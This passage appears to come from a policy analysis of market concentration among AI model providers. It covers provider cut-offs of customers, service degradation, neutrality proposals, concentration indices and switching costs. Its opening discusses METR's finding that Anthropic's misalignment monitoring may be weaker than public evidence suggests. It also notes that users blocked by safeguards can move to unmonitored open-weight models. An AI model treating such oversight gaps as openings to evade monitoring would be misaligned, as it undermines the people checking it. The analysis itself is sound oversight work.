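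METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

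This weakens the case for central safeguards. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, that becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable, and safety will then depend on safeguards that METR couldn't confirm would work. But the review dealt with misaligned models rather than customers who misuse them, so it provides little evidence about misuse filters. The evidence on those filters is the eleven-month gap and Anthropic's statement in November that its classifiers weren't good enough. Anthropic disclosed both, to its credit, but relying on a company's disclosures misses any gaps it hasn't found.

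The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything, though it made no redactions. On 5 November, METR followed with a closer assessment of how far AI was speeding up research inside the company, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning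 threshold.

Outside evaluators can now learn much more than they can disclose. Anthropic has since embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls employee-like access, which should improve the checking. A bank that pays to use Claude will still see the conclusions without most of the evidence. Competition was the reason for the redactions, so even a market of three or four close rivals seems to have enough of it to keep safety evidence secret.

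### Would three or four rivals race less than ten?

The remaining part of the argument is that companies may spend more on safeguards when they face less competition. Korinek and Vipra (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market tends towards a few large producers because training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. They think this would do a lot of ordinary harm, such as higher prices and regulatory capture. But they also see a possible benefit, because competitive pressure may lead producers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research.

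They offer this only as a possibility. They advise keeping the market open to new entrants and perhaps regulating the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, including through safety standards. They don't suggest that concentration could replace regulation.

Whether a few rivals would behave better than many depends on what drives the race. A toy calculation gives different answers for different drivers.

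| | One provider | Four equal providers | Ten equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that one provider would pay to spare the industry a $100 million loss | $100 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| Chance that some rival overtakes a provider during a six-week delay | None | 49% | 87% |
| Each provider's spending on the race, as a share of the prize | None | 19% | 9% |
| All providers' spending on the race, as a share of the prize | None | 75% | 90% |

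The top row assumes that an accident at any company would hurt every company in the industry in proportion to its market share. If a precaution prevents a $100 million loss to the industry, a provider with a quarter of the market saves $25 million, so it will pay $20 million for the precaution. One of ten equal providers would not, because it would save only $10 million. Neither will pay $30 million. Even a monopolist would not count the harm to people outside the industry, which could be much larger.

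In the second row, each rival has an independent 20% chance of launching a better model during the delay. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, with three rivals and 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%, with nine. Waiting is clearly easier in the smaller market, though the risk of losing the lead is still high.

The last two rows come from a standard economic model of a contest, in which *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V* and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In equilibrium, each firm spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Four firms spend somewhat less in total than ten, but each of the four spends about twice as much as each of the ten because it has a better chance of winning. Having four firms could therefore be worse than having ten if accidents depend on how hard each firm competes, but it is better if they depend on how many firms are competing.

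Monopoly does well on every row if its other effects are ignored, but the advantage of four providers over ten is much less certain. The current market also appears to put companies under competitive pressure. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and he described a six-week delay as very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay anyway. That might be because it has few enough rivals to tolerate one, or because its leaders cared more than most would about the reasons for it, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

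Amodei also thinks companies can compete on safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This presumably works best among a few well-known employers that compete for the same people, which favours a small field. However, he gives no figures, and he says the effect is stronger for the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front induces others to race on capabilities too. If the leader's safety practices are still inadequate, other companies' copying them does little to make up for that.

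### Where do the refused users go?

Strict safeguards at the main providers could also push the most dangerous users to models without any. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and the provider stops 80 of them. If all 80 give up, misuse falls by 80%. If half of them, probably the more determined half, move to an open-weight model, misuse falls by only 40%, and no provider can see what those 40 people are doing.

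The safeguards still have some use. Forty people gave up, and the rest may have had to settle for a weaker model. If the open-weight models catch up within a year, the safeguards will have delayed attackers by about a year. That might be enough time to patch the software an attacker had in mind, but is less likely to be enough to prepare for a new biological weapon. RANE sees a similar problem between countries, and warns that American limits on releases could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

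Providers can lose fewer users to unmonitored models by loosening the rules for people they have vetted, as OpenAI does for some life-science developers. A virologist who gets useful answers that way has less reason to switch. Vetting won't retain people who can't pass it, and the effect of central safeguards on them depends mostly on how good the free unmonitored models are.

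## The view that providers who compete with their customers are the problem

A provider can shut out a competitor with the same power it uses to shut out a malware writer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell model access to thousands of companies and increasingly sell products that compete with those companies' own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) calls this an inherent conflict of interest, because a provider can deny or degrade its rivals' access to the model while keeping full access for itself.

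Providers are moving into applications mainly because the margins are better. According to Brookings, the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart, which reduces the profit on selling access to them, while the cost of data centres keeps rising. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, competes directly with Cursor, which is built largely on Anthropic's models and is one of the company's best customers. In February 2026 Anthropic added tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised software to those professions, fell sharply.

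Providers also invest in some of their customers. OpenAI's startup fund put money into Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models among others. *AI Neutrality*, a report by Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that OpenAI now has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups and that no law stops it. The report doesn't show that OpenAI has done so, but it cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a model provider it had partnered with.

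People who hold this view mostly worry about innovation and fair competition, but competition between providers and their customers also matters for safety. A developer that loses access to a model at a few days' notice may have to switch to another before testing it properly. If providers can refuse service for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure, outsiders have less reason to trust genuine safety measures.

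### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's commercial terms, as Brookings quoted them in March 2026, forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". This covers more than training a rival model. Google tells developers not to use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI forbids using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

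Anthropic's policy is much wider than Google's or OpenAI's, though Brookings treats the three as similar. The quoted Google and OpenAI clauses wouldn't affect the firm behind the lamp-shop assistant, because it doesn't train models. But the firm could be in breach of Anthropic's clause as soon as Anthropic launched a customer-service assistant. Anthropic doesn't always enforce the clause, since it went on supplying Cursor after launching Claude Code. But Anthropic decides when to enforce it, so a developer can't rely on an exception.

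### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic carried out the three best-known cut-offs. The first affected Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant let users choose among several companies' models. News reports said in mid-April 2025 that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May that the two had reached a deal. In early June, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for three Claude models with less than a week's notice (five days, according to Ramzanali and Rajan). Brookings dates the cut-off to April, but that is when the takeover talks became public.

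An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after Windsurf's announcement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf had said in its announcement that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and feared Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry. The announcement is now online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), because Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, later bought Windsurf.

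Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* distinguishes two possible motives. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid helping OpenAI, as Kaplan said, or to weaken a competitor of Claude Code. Later events fit the first motive better. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Cognition announced on 14 July that it was buying the company. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model that Anthropic had not previously supplied to Windsurf directly. Windsurf still competed with Claude Code, but OpenAI was no longer about to own it. The timing doesn't prove the motive, and Anthropic may simply have had more computing capacity by then.

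In the second cut-off, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. The news broke on 1 August. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic told OpenAI that it had lost access for violating the terms of service, which suggests that OpenAI got little or no warning. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and the decision disappointing.

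This case involves safety most directly, because a company can learn a lot by running the same safety tests on its own model and a rival's. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported. But *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's claim that it had already been using its access for benchmarking and safety improvements. Evaluation is hard to separate from competitive use, since a test that shows where Claude writes better code also shows OpenAI what to improve in its own model.

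In January 2026 Anthropic stopped staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. They seem to have had no warning, since a memo from Tony Wu, one of xAI's founders, said that many of them had probably already noticed that Claude wasn't responding. According to the memo, which VentureBeat quoted, Cursor called this a new Anthropic policy for "all its major competitors". Wu expected xAI to become less productive but thought the cut-off would push it to build its own coding product and models, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Because xAI was using Claude as a customer of Cursor, the case shows that a provider's terms can reach companies that have no contract with it for the access they lose.

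These cases are weaker evidence for the general worry than they first appear. OpenAI and xAI train their own models, and only Windsurf was an ordinary downstream developer. The cases show that Anthropic will cut off rival labs and a firm that one of them is about to buy, but not that it will cut off customers just because it has entered their market.

### Did the firms find other suppliers?

Brookings itself raises the objection that cutting off a rival destroys it only if the rival has nowhere else to go. In early 2026, a coding tool that lost access to Claude could use comparable models from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI and xAI had their own models. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere within days, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of its usual rate. Some frustrated users still left, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, but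 the company survived long enough for Cognition to buy it.

Two of Windsurf's three substitutes still used Claude, one through other companies that host Anthropic's models and the other through an Anthropic account. Only the third, Gemini, made Windsurf less dependent on Anthropic, which had cut it off.

A replacement model can also keep a product running but make it less safe. Windsurf already offered many models, and a programmer can usually test the code that a new one produces. The lamp-shop firm would have less than a week to find out whether another model still sends electrical faults to a human. Brookings also suggests cheap open-weight Chinese models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, as a way around a blockade by American providers. This option is less reassuring for safety than for competition, because a firm that runs such a model itself also loses the provider's filters and monitoring.

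### Degrading a rival's service without cutting it off

A cut-off is public, and the customer knows to look for another supplier. A provider could instead give a competing customer slightly slower or less reliable service, or withhold new features, while charging the same price. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier denies or degrades an input that its downstream rivals need.

Suppose the lamp-shop firm serves 1,000 shops and its provider launches a competing assistant. The provider makes $20 a month per shop from selling the firm access to its model, and $60 a month per shop from its own assistant. The provider then slows the firm's answers a little, and 100 shops leave. Half of them buy the provider's assistant, and the rest go back to answering the phone. The provider gains 50 × $60, or $3,000 a month, and loses 100 × $20, or $2,000 a month, so it makes $1,000 a month more than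 before.

That calculation changes if the firm can leave. If it moves all its shops to another provider and wins back those it lost, the original provider loses the full $20,000 a month and gains nothing. If the chance of this is *x*, slowing the service is profitable only when $1,000 × (1 − *x*) is more than $20,000 × *x*, so *x* must be below about 5%. For a provider that made $200 per shop on its own assistant, the limit would be about 29%. A provider that made $30 per shop from access and $60 from its assistant would gain nothing from slowing the service, even if the firm could never leave.

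Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out a general version with one provider that sells access to several downstream rivals and also has its own application. An application's quality is *αq* + (1 − *α*)*e*, where *q* is the quality of the model service that the application receives, *e* is the effort its developer puts in, and *α* is the weight of the model service. The provider first sets the price of access and the service quality for itself and for its rivals. Developers then decide whether to enter the market and how much effort to invest, and consumers choose among the applications. The gap between the service the provider gives itself and the service it gives its rivals is

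Δ*q* = (1/*γ*) × { *α* *m* *s*ᵤ [(1 − *s*ᵤ) + *s*] − *pρη*/*q* }

Here *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own application, *s*ᵤ is that application's market share, and *s* is each rival's share. The price of access is *p*, the probability that a rival enters is *ρ*, and *η* measures how strongly entry depends on service quality. The *q* in the last term is the quality that rivals receive, and *γ* measures how quickly quality becomes expensive to supply.

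The first part inside the braces is the profit from winning customers. Some customers come because the provider's own application improves and some because its rivals' applications get worse. The second part is the access revenue that the provider loses when rivals leave or never start. Degrading the service is profitable only when the first part is larger. The provider therefore has more incentive to do it when its own application has a higher margin, and less when the price of access is higher.

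Easy switching shrinks the gap by raising *η*, which measures how readily rivals respond to a drop in quality by closing down, moving to another provider or sending some of their requests elsewhere. Besanson expects the incentive to be strongest where a product is built around one model's features, and weaker where software lets developers swap models easily. Besanson's model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover how three would react to one another.

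Lock-in can make the problem worse over time. In an extension of the model, the provider treats everyone equally at first, then degrades the service once its rivals have built their products around it. A firm that could make $50,000 a year with another provider, but would have to spend $20,000 to switch, will stay for the first year if it makes at least $30,000 by staying, so the provider can take most of the $20,000 difference.

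Rivals that get worse service also put less effort into their own products, because that effort would win them fewer customers. Besanson counts this as lost innovation. Some of that effort presumably goes into testing and safety checks, so a degraded product might also be less carefully supervised.

The formula is more useful than the figures Besanson gives for real companies. Besanson reports an implied gap of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, and describes these as rough comparisons, not estimates. But they don't follow from the formula. With the paper's inputs for Google (*α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and *γ* = 1), the first part of the formula can't exceed 0.16 whatever the market shares are, and the formula then subtracts the lost revenue. The ranking of companies therefore deserves little weight.

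According to Besanson, there was no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than rival tools built on its API, but nobody had measured this systematically. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through its API at the same time of day, for months, and comparing speed, errors and limits. Even then, differences may be hard to attribute to favouritism, because the provider's own product may add instructions or reuse stored answers. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, some developers complained that the previous version had become worse. Anthropic denied deliberately redirecting computing power away from it. To outsiders, a capacity shortage could have looked much the same as deliberate degradation.

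### When integration helps users

A provider's own application can also be better because the provider doesn't pay for access to its own model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a provider and a single downstream developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer rents the provider's model and invests in adapting it. In the second, a competing model arrives, and the developer can switch. The developer's experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to adapt again, but technical information the provider has published also makes the competing model cheaper to adapt.

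If the two companies merge, neither pays the other an access fee. The merged firm keeps all the revenue from each use, so it invests more in the application and gains more experience with the model. But in the paper's main case, it has to stay with its own model even if the newcomer's model would be cheaper to adapt.

Both effects are large under the paper's illustrative values. The developer earns 5 per unit of use, for example from subscriptions or advertising, and without a merger it pays the provider 2.5 of that in the first period. A merger removes this fee, which doubles first-period investment from 3.1 to 6.25. If experience doesn't reduce later adaptation costs, the merged firm invests 6.25 again in the second period, while an independent developer that switched models would invest 14.1. In that case, users are more than 60% worse off over both periods with the merger. They are better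 off only if experience cuts the merged firm's later adaptation costs by at least a little over half.

These results don't contradict Besanson. Xu and colleagues model only one downstream developer, so a merged firm has no downstream rivals to give worse service to. Besanson models only one provider, so nobody has a choice of AI models to lose. A real provider can build a better product for its own users and still treat its competitors badly. Brookings accepts this and thinks banning providers from selling applications would make no sense.

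### A duty to treat similar customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule instead, inspired by the net neutrality rules that stop broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic. Their draft law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to model versions. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as similar customers could buy it on the same terms. The rule would also cover the provider's own products and companies it has invested in.

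The draft would bar providers from charging customers for switching models or using several at once, favouring their own affiliates when computing power is scarce, or using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It would also require them to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusing service. It would apply to any provider, however small, that offers a foundation model across state lines. Besanson would limit similar duties to providers that meet four tests, including measured discrimination and high switching costs, and would tolerate small differences in service.

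The ban on using customers' information could indirectly help safety. Providers keep logs to catch misuse, and those logs can also show which products customers are building and which are popular. A developer that fears being copied therefore has good reason to ask for an exemption from logging. It might accept monitoring more readily if the law barred the provider's product teams from using what the safety team sees, though someone would have to check that the product teams complied.

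Ramzanali and Rajan say that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The outcome is less clear for OpenAI and xAI, because a court would have to decide whether a lab that trains competing models is similarly situated to a customer such as a bank. Anthropic's claim of limited capacity would also be hard to judge. If it was true, the rule might have required Anthropic to slow Claude Code along with everyone else's tools.

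The rule is unlikely to be adopted. American antitrust law often lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with a competitor, and Brookings expects no help from Congress in the current political climate. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar discrimination by large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*).

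### Can a neutral provider still refuse dangerous customers?

Safeguards often depend on treating customers differently, as OpenAI does when it gives vetted life-science developers a less restricted service. The draft mostly allows this because it bans only unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. It also lists exceptions for companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on sanctions lists, and for entities the government has identified as security risks.

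The draft law's exception for misuse is badly worded. The list of exceptions begins by stating that nothing in the law requires a provider to do what follows. This works for the first item, since a provider need not serve a sanctioned company. But the last item is protecting against fraud and other malicious or illegal activity, and handling security incidents. Read literally, the draft doesn't require providers to protect against misuse, when it was presumably meant to let them refuse service in order to do so. The rest of the report makes that intention fairly clear. Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text only as a sample, and a legislator could fix the wording in one line.

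Even with better wording, the exception would cover bad intentions, illegal acts and security incidents but not carelessness. A company might sell a medical chatbot without any human review and ignore its provider's warnings, all without malice and perhaps without breaking any law. The provider could still argue that refusing to serve the company was reasonable, but it might have to do so in court, since the report suggests that Congress could let private parties sue. A provider worried about being sued might then keep a careless customer for longer than it should.

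The opposite danger is that a provider gives a safety reason for a commercial decision. Safety and commercial motives can be hard to separate even when the safety reason is real. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would stop supplying Cursor, a competitor of its own coding tool. It cited past breaches of contract and the need for "safety at scale". Anthropic gave no safety reason for the Windsurf or OpenAI cut-offs, so those cases don't show how a regulator could detect a false safety reason.

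Besanson examines this problem in cases where a provider withholds its strongest model from most customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 partners under Project Glasswing. In Besanson's model, such a restriction can profit the provider and still benefit society if the harm it prevents is larger than the harm it does to competition. A profit motive therefore doesn't show that the provider's safety reason is false.

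Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the provider publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable need for the model, and says what technical conditions would allow a wider release. In Besanson's judgement, Anthropic met all three requirements, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. Admitting competitors is probably the most useful of these tests, since a provider using safety as a cover would struggle to explain why it had left out a rival with equally good security.

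These conditions suit a planned release better than an urgent decision about one account. A provider that finds that a customer's product is helping people write malware can't publish its reasons before acting, and publishing all the evidence afterwards could teach other attackers how to avoid detection. A regulator could instead examine the evidence confidentially and check whether the provider had cut off other customers, and restricted its own products, for the same behaviour.

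## How concentrated the market is and whether developers can leave

A provider that cuts off a customer or lets its filters weaken does less damage if the customer can move its product to another provider. All three views therefore depend on how much of the market a few providers hold and how hard it is for developers to switch between them.

### Who gets the money

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in a market. Competition authorities usually express those shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, instead of the 1 it would score with fractions. The American authorities call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

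According to Brookings, Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration. The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many small firms split it and 144 if one firm has all of it, so the HHI was at most 2,914. The shares cover only spending on API access, although Brookings applies them to all enterprise spending on AI.

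Newer figures show far more concentration. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise AI, puts Anthropic at 55% of API spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. That gives an HHI between 4,067 and 4,092, roughly equivalent to two and a half equal-sized firms. The earlier example had 100 products that fail whenever their supplier does. If products are divided among suppliers in the same proportions as spending, the variance in daily failures would rise from about 27 to about 40 in a single year.

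The 2025 shares that Brookings cites also come from Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The newer report uses a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers that the polling company Morning Consult ran in September, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models, whereas Menlo gave it 27% at roughly the same time. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's figures put a company it had invested in first. The two surveys also asked different people, with a16z's covering 100 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But the HHI doesn't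 depend on which company leads, and a 56% share alone contributes 3,136 to it.

Anthropic's share is lower when measured by number of companies instead of spending. In a survey of 162 enterprises in August, 33% mainly used OpenAI's platform to build AI agents, 24% used Google's and 11% used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Some of the difference is probably because a company can spend heavily on Claude without building on Anthropic's agent tools.

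The only earlier figures for the trend come from another Menlo report, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). Those figures measure usage, so part of the rise after mid-2025 may come from the change of measure.

| Measure | Date | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage (Tully and colleagues) | Mid-2025 | 32%, 25%, 20%, 9%, 1% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| API spending (Brookings, from Menlo) | Late 2025 | 40%, 27%, 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
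| Spending on models (a16z) | Late 2025 | 56% | At least 3,136 |
| Main agent platform (Marshall) | August 2026 | 33%, 24%, 11% | At least 1,770 |
| API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 55%, 31%, 9% | 4,067 to 4,092 |

Only the agent-platform figure could fall below the American threshold, and it leaves out about a third of the enterprises' choices.

### Counting relationships instead of revenue

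Cen and colleagues measured concentration in their map of the AI supply chain without spending data. For each of their 36 starting providers, their software searched Google month by month for words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". It collected over 13,000 documents, and a language model went through each one twice, listing who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They couldn't check the sources of four, and one described a completed deal as a proposal.

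The AI model part of the map contains 1,204 organisations, and the best-connected tenth of them hold 84.6% of the relationships. Yet its HHI is only 0.036, or 360 on the 10,000-point scale, which is less than a tenth of the figure for API spending.

For example, a hypothetical market has two providers with ten customers each. One provider earns $90 million from its customers and the other earns $10 million. By revenue, the HHI is 90² + 10², or 8,200. If every customer counts equally, each provider has half the market and the HHI is 50² + 50², or 5,000.

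The map counts both ends of every relationship, so customers get a share too. With 20 relationships there are 40 ends. Each provider holds a quarter of them and each customer a fortieth, which lowers the HHI to 1,375, although the market is the same in all three calculations. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

Their map is also a poor guide to the trend. They conclude that concentration has increased since late 2022 because the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), the top tenth's share and 1/HHI have all trended upwards. But 1/HHI is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, so a rise would mean that concentration has fallen on that measure.

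Either the paper's text has the direction wrong or the measures disagree, which can happen as a network grows. When a network grows from 100 organisations to 1,000, its top tenth grows from ten organisations to a hundred. If the ten share 80% of the relationships equally, and the hundred later share 85% equally, the top tenth's share rises while the HHI falls from about 640 to about 70. The spending figures are better evidence of how many model providers the world relies on, even though they come from investors.

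### The case that leaving is easy

A high Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) shows that a market is concentrated, but it doesn't prove that developers can't leave their provider. If developers could switch in an afternoon, even two providers would have to treat them fairly well.

Brookings cites Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, who calls language models commodities. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes much further, arguing that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning in January 2025, using published techniques and at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan says open-weight models had caught up with commercial ones for most tasks by March 2026.

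Buyers haven't behaved as if that were true. If models were commodities, companies would buy the cheapest, but about 96% of their spending on models still goes to closed ones, which cost more than five times as much per token. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.)

Market shares can change rapidly even if no existing product switches providers, so these changes don't show that customers can leave. Google fell from 21% of API spending to 9% in a year, but enterprise spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in that time. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled. New projects going to Anthropic would be enough to explain Google's smaller share.

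Some developers do switch providers. OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models, and developers can switch between them by changing a name in the request. On 30 November 2026, OpenRouter users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). 吕's *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (2026) reports that by 1 November, Chinese models had processed more tokens on OpenRouter than American ones for 27 weeks in a row. OpenRouter presumably attracts the developers who most want to switch, though, so these figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

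New suppliers are also appearing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, which handles companies' spending. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, up from 4.1% a month earlier, but about seven times as many paid Anthropic.

### What it takes to replace a model

Most companies that replace the model in a working product need weeks of additional engineering. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a production system while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond swapping the model itself, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. Companies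 often had to rework the application or go back to the old model.

These figures probably understate how hard it is to leave a provider. The survey covered any replacement of a model, including moves to a newer model from the same company. The companies also chose when to switch, whereas Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice. Companies that expected the most trouble may never have tried to switch.

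Developers who switch models have to adjust everything they fitted to the old one. An instruction that works for one model may be too vague for another, or so emphatic that the second model refuses harmless requests. Models also differ in how they call outside tools and how reliably they produce the exact format that the next piece of software requires. A company that built on the provider's agent platform has to replace that too.

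Then the developer has to test the result. Suppose the lamp-shop firm wants to be 95% sure that a new model mishandles fewer than one electrical question in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 test conversations with no failures, since a model that fails once in 1,000 would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one conversation goes wrong, the firm has to change its instructions and start again. Software can run the conversations overnight, but a person has to decide what counts as mishandling.

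Before a bank can test a model internally, it needs security assessments, checks on the provider, data-handling agreements and access controls, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Many candidate models come from companies the bank has no commercial relationship with. Public test scores help narrow the choice, but a model that leads on a general test may reason badly about compliance documents.

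Providers' pricing hints at how likely they think customers are to leave. Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. OpenAI has responded by being more flexible, which suggests it thinks some of Anthropic's customers will switch.

The biggest customers have the most bargaining power. Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue between January and September 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Kharazian finds that, among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Either provider would notice losing one of those businesses, but not the lamp-shop firm.

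### Do most developers keep a second provider ready?

Multi-homing means building a product so that it can run on several providers' models. Its main safety benefit is failover, which means switching to a substitute when the usual model is unavailable. Trout and colleagues say in their insurance report that most developers keep "hot backups" with other providers, ready to take over immediately. If that were true, outages would be much less of a worry.

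Many companies pay more than one provider. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI. In a separate panel of about 1,000 larger companies, cited by a16z, around 85% use OpenAI and about 55% use Anthropic, so at least about 40% use both. Large companies often run Claude alongside OpenAI's models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

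But payment data can't show whether a company that pays two providers could use one as a backup for the other. Suppose a company's programmers use Claude, its customer-service team uses GPT, and neither model can take over the other's work. If each provider fails on 1% of days, independently of the other, something in the company stops working on about 2% of days, twice as often as with a single provider. If each model could take over the other's work, everything would stop on only one day in 10,000.

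Marshall's survey of model replacements comes closer to testing the insurers' claim. A developer with a hot backup has already adapted its product to a second model, so replacing the first should take very little work. Yet only 13% of the companies that had replaced a model found it almost effortless. This isn't conclusive, because about half the companies hadn't replaced a model, and some of those may have backups they've never needed. Even so, the claim is probably right about accounts and contracts but wrong about tested substitutes.

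A developer with two suppliers may still depend on one model. McEachran reports that Amazon and Google brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 by reselling its models. A developer that buys Claude directly and keeps an Amazon account as a backup is protected if Anthropic's own servers fail, but not if Anthropic withdraws the model. Suppliers and models are easy to confuse. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found 68% of enterprises using "Google Cloud or Gemini" in production, a category that doesn't separate Google's models from everything else on Google's cloud.

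Working failover can still make a product less safe. Suppose the shops that use the assistant together receive 1,000 electrical questions a day. The main model wrongly answers five instead of passing them to a human, while the poorly tested backup wrongly answers 50. If the main model is down for four days a year, failover produces 200 dangerous answers. Without a backup, the chat window would have shown an error message and a phone number. The firm could limit the backup to order tracking and send every electrical question to a person, but it would have to write and test that rule before an outage. But for a product that people rely on in an emergency, a mediocre answer may be much better than none.

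### The gap between open-weight and closed models

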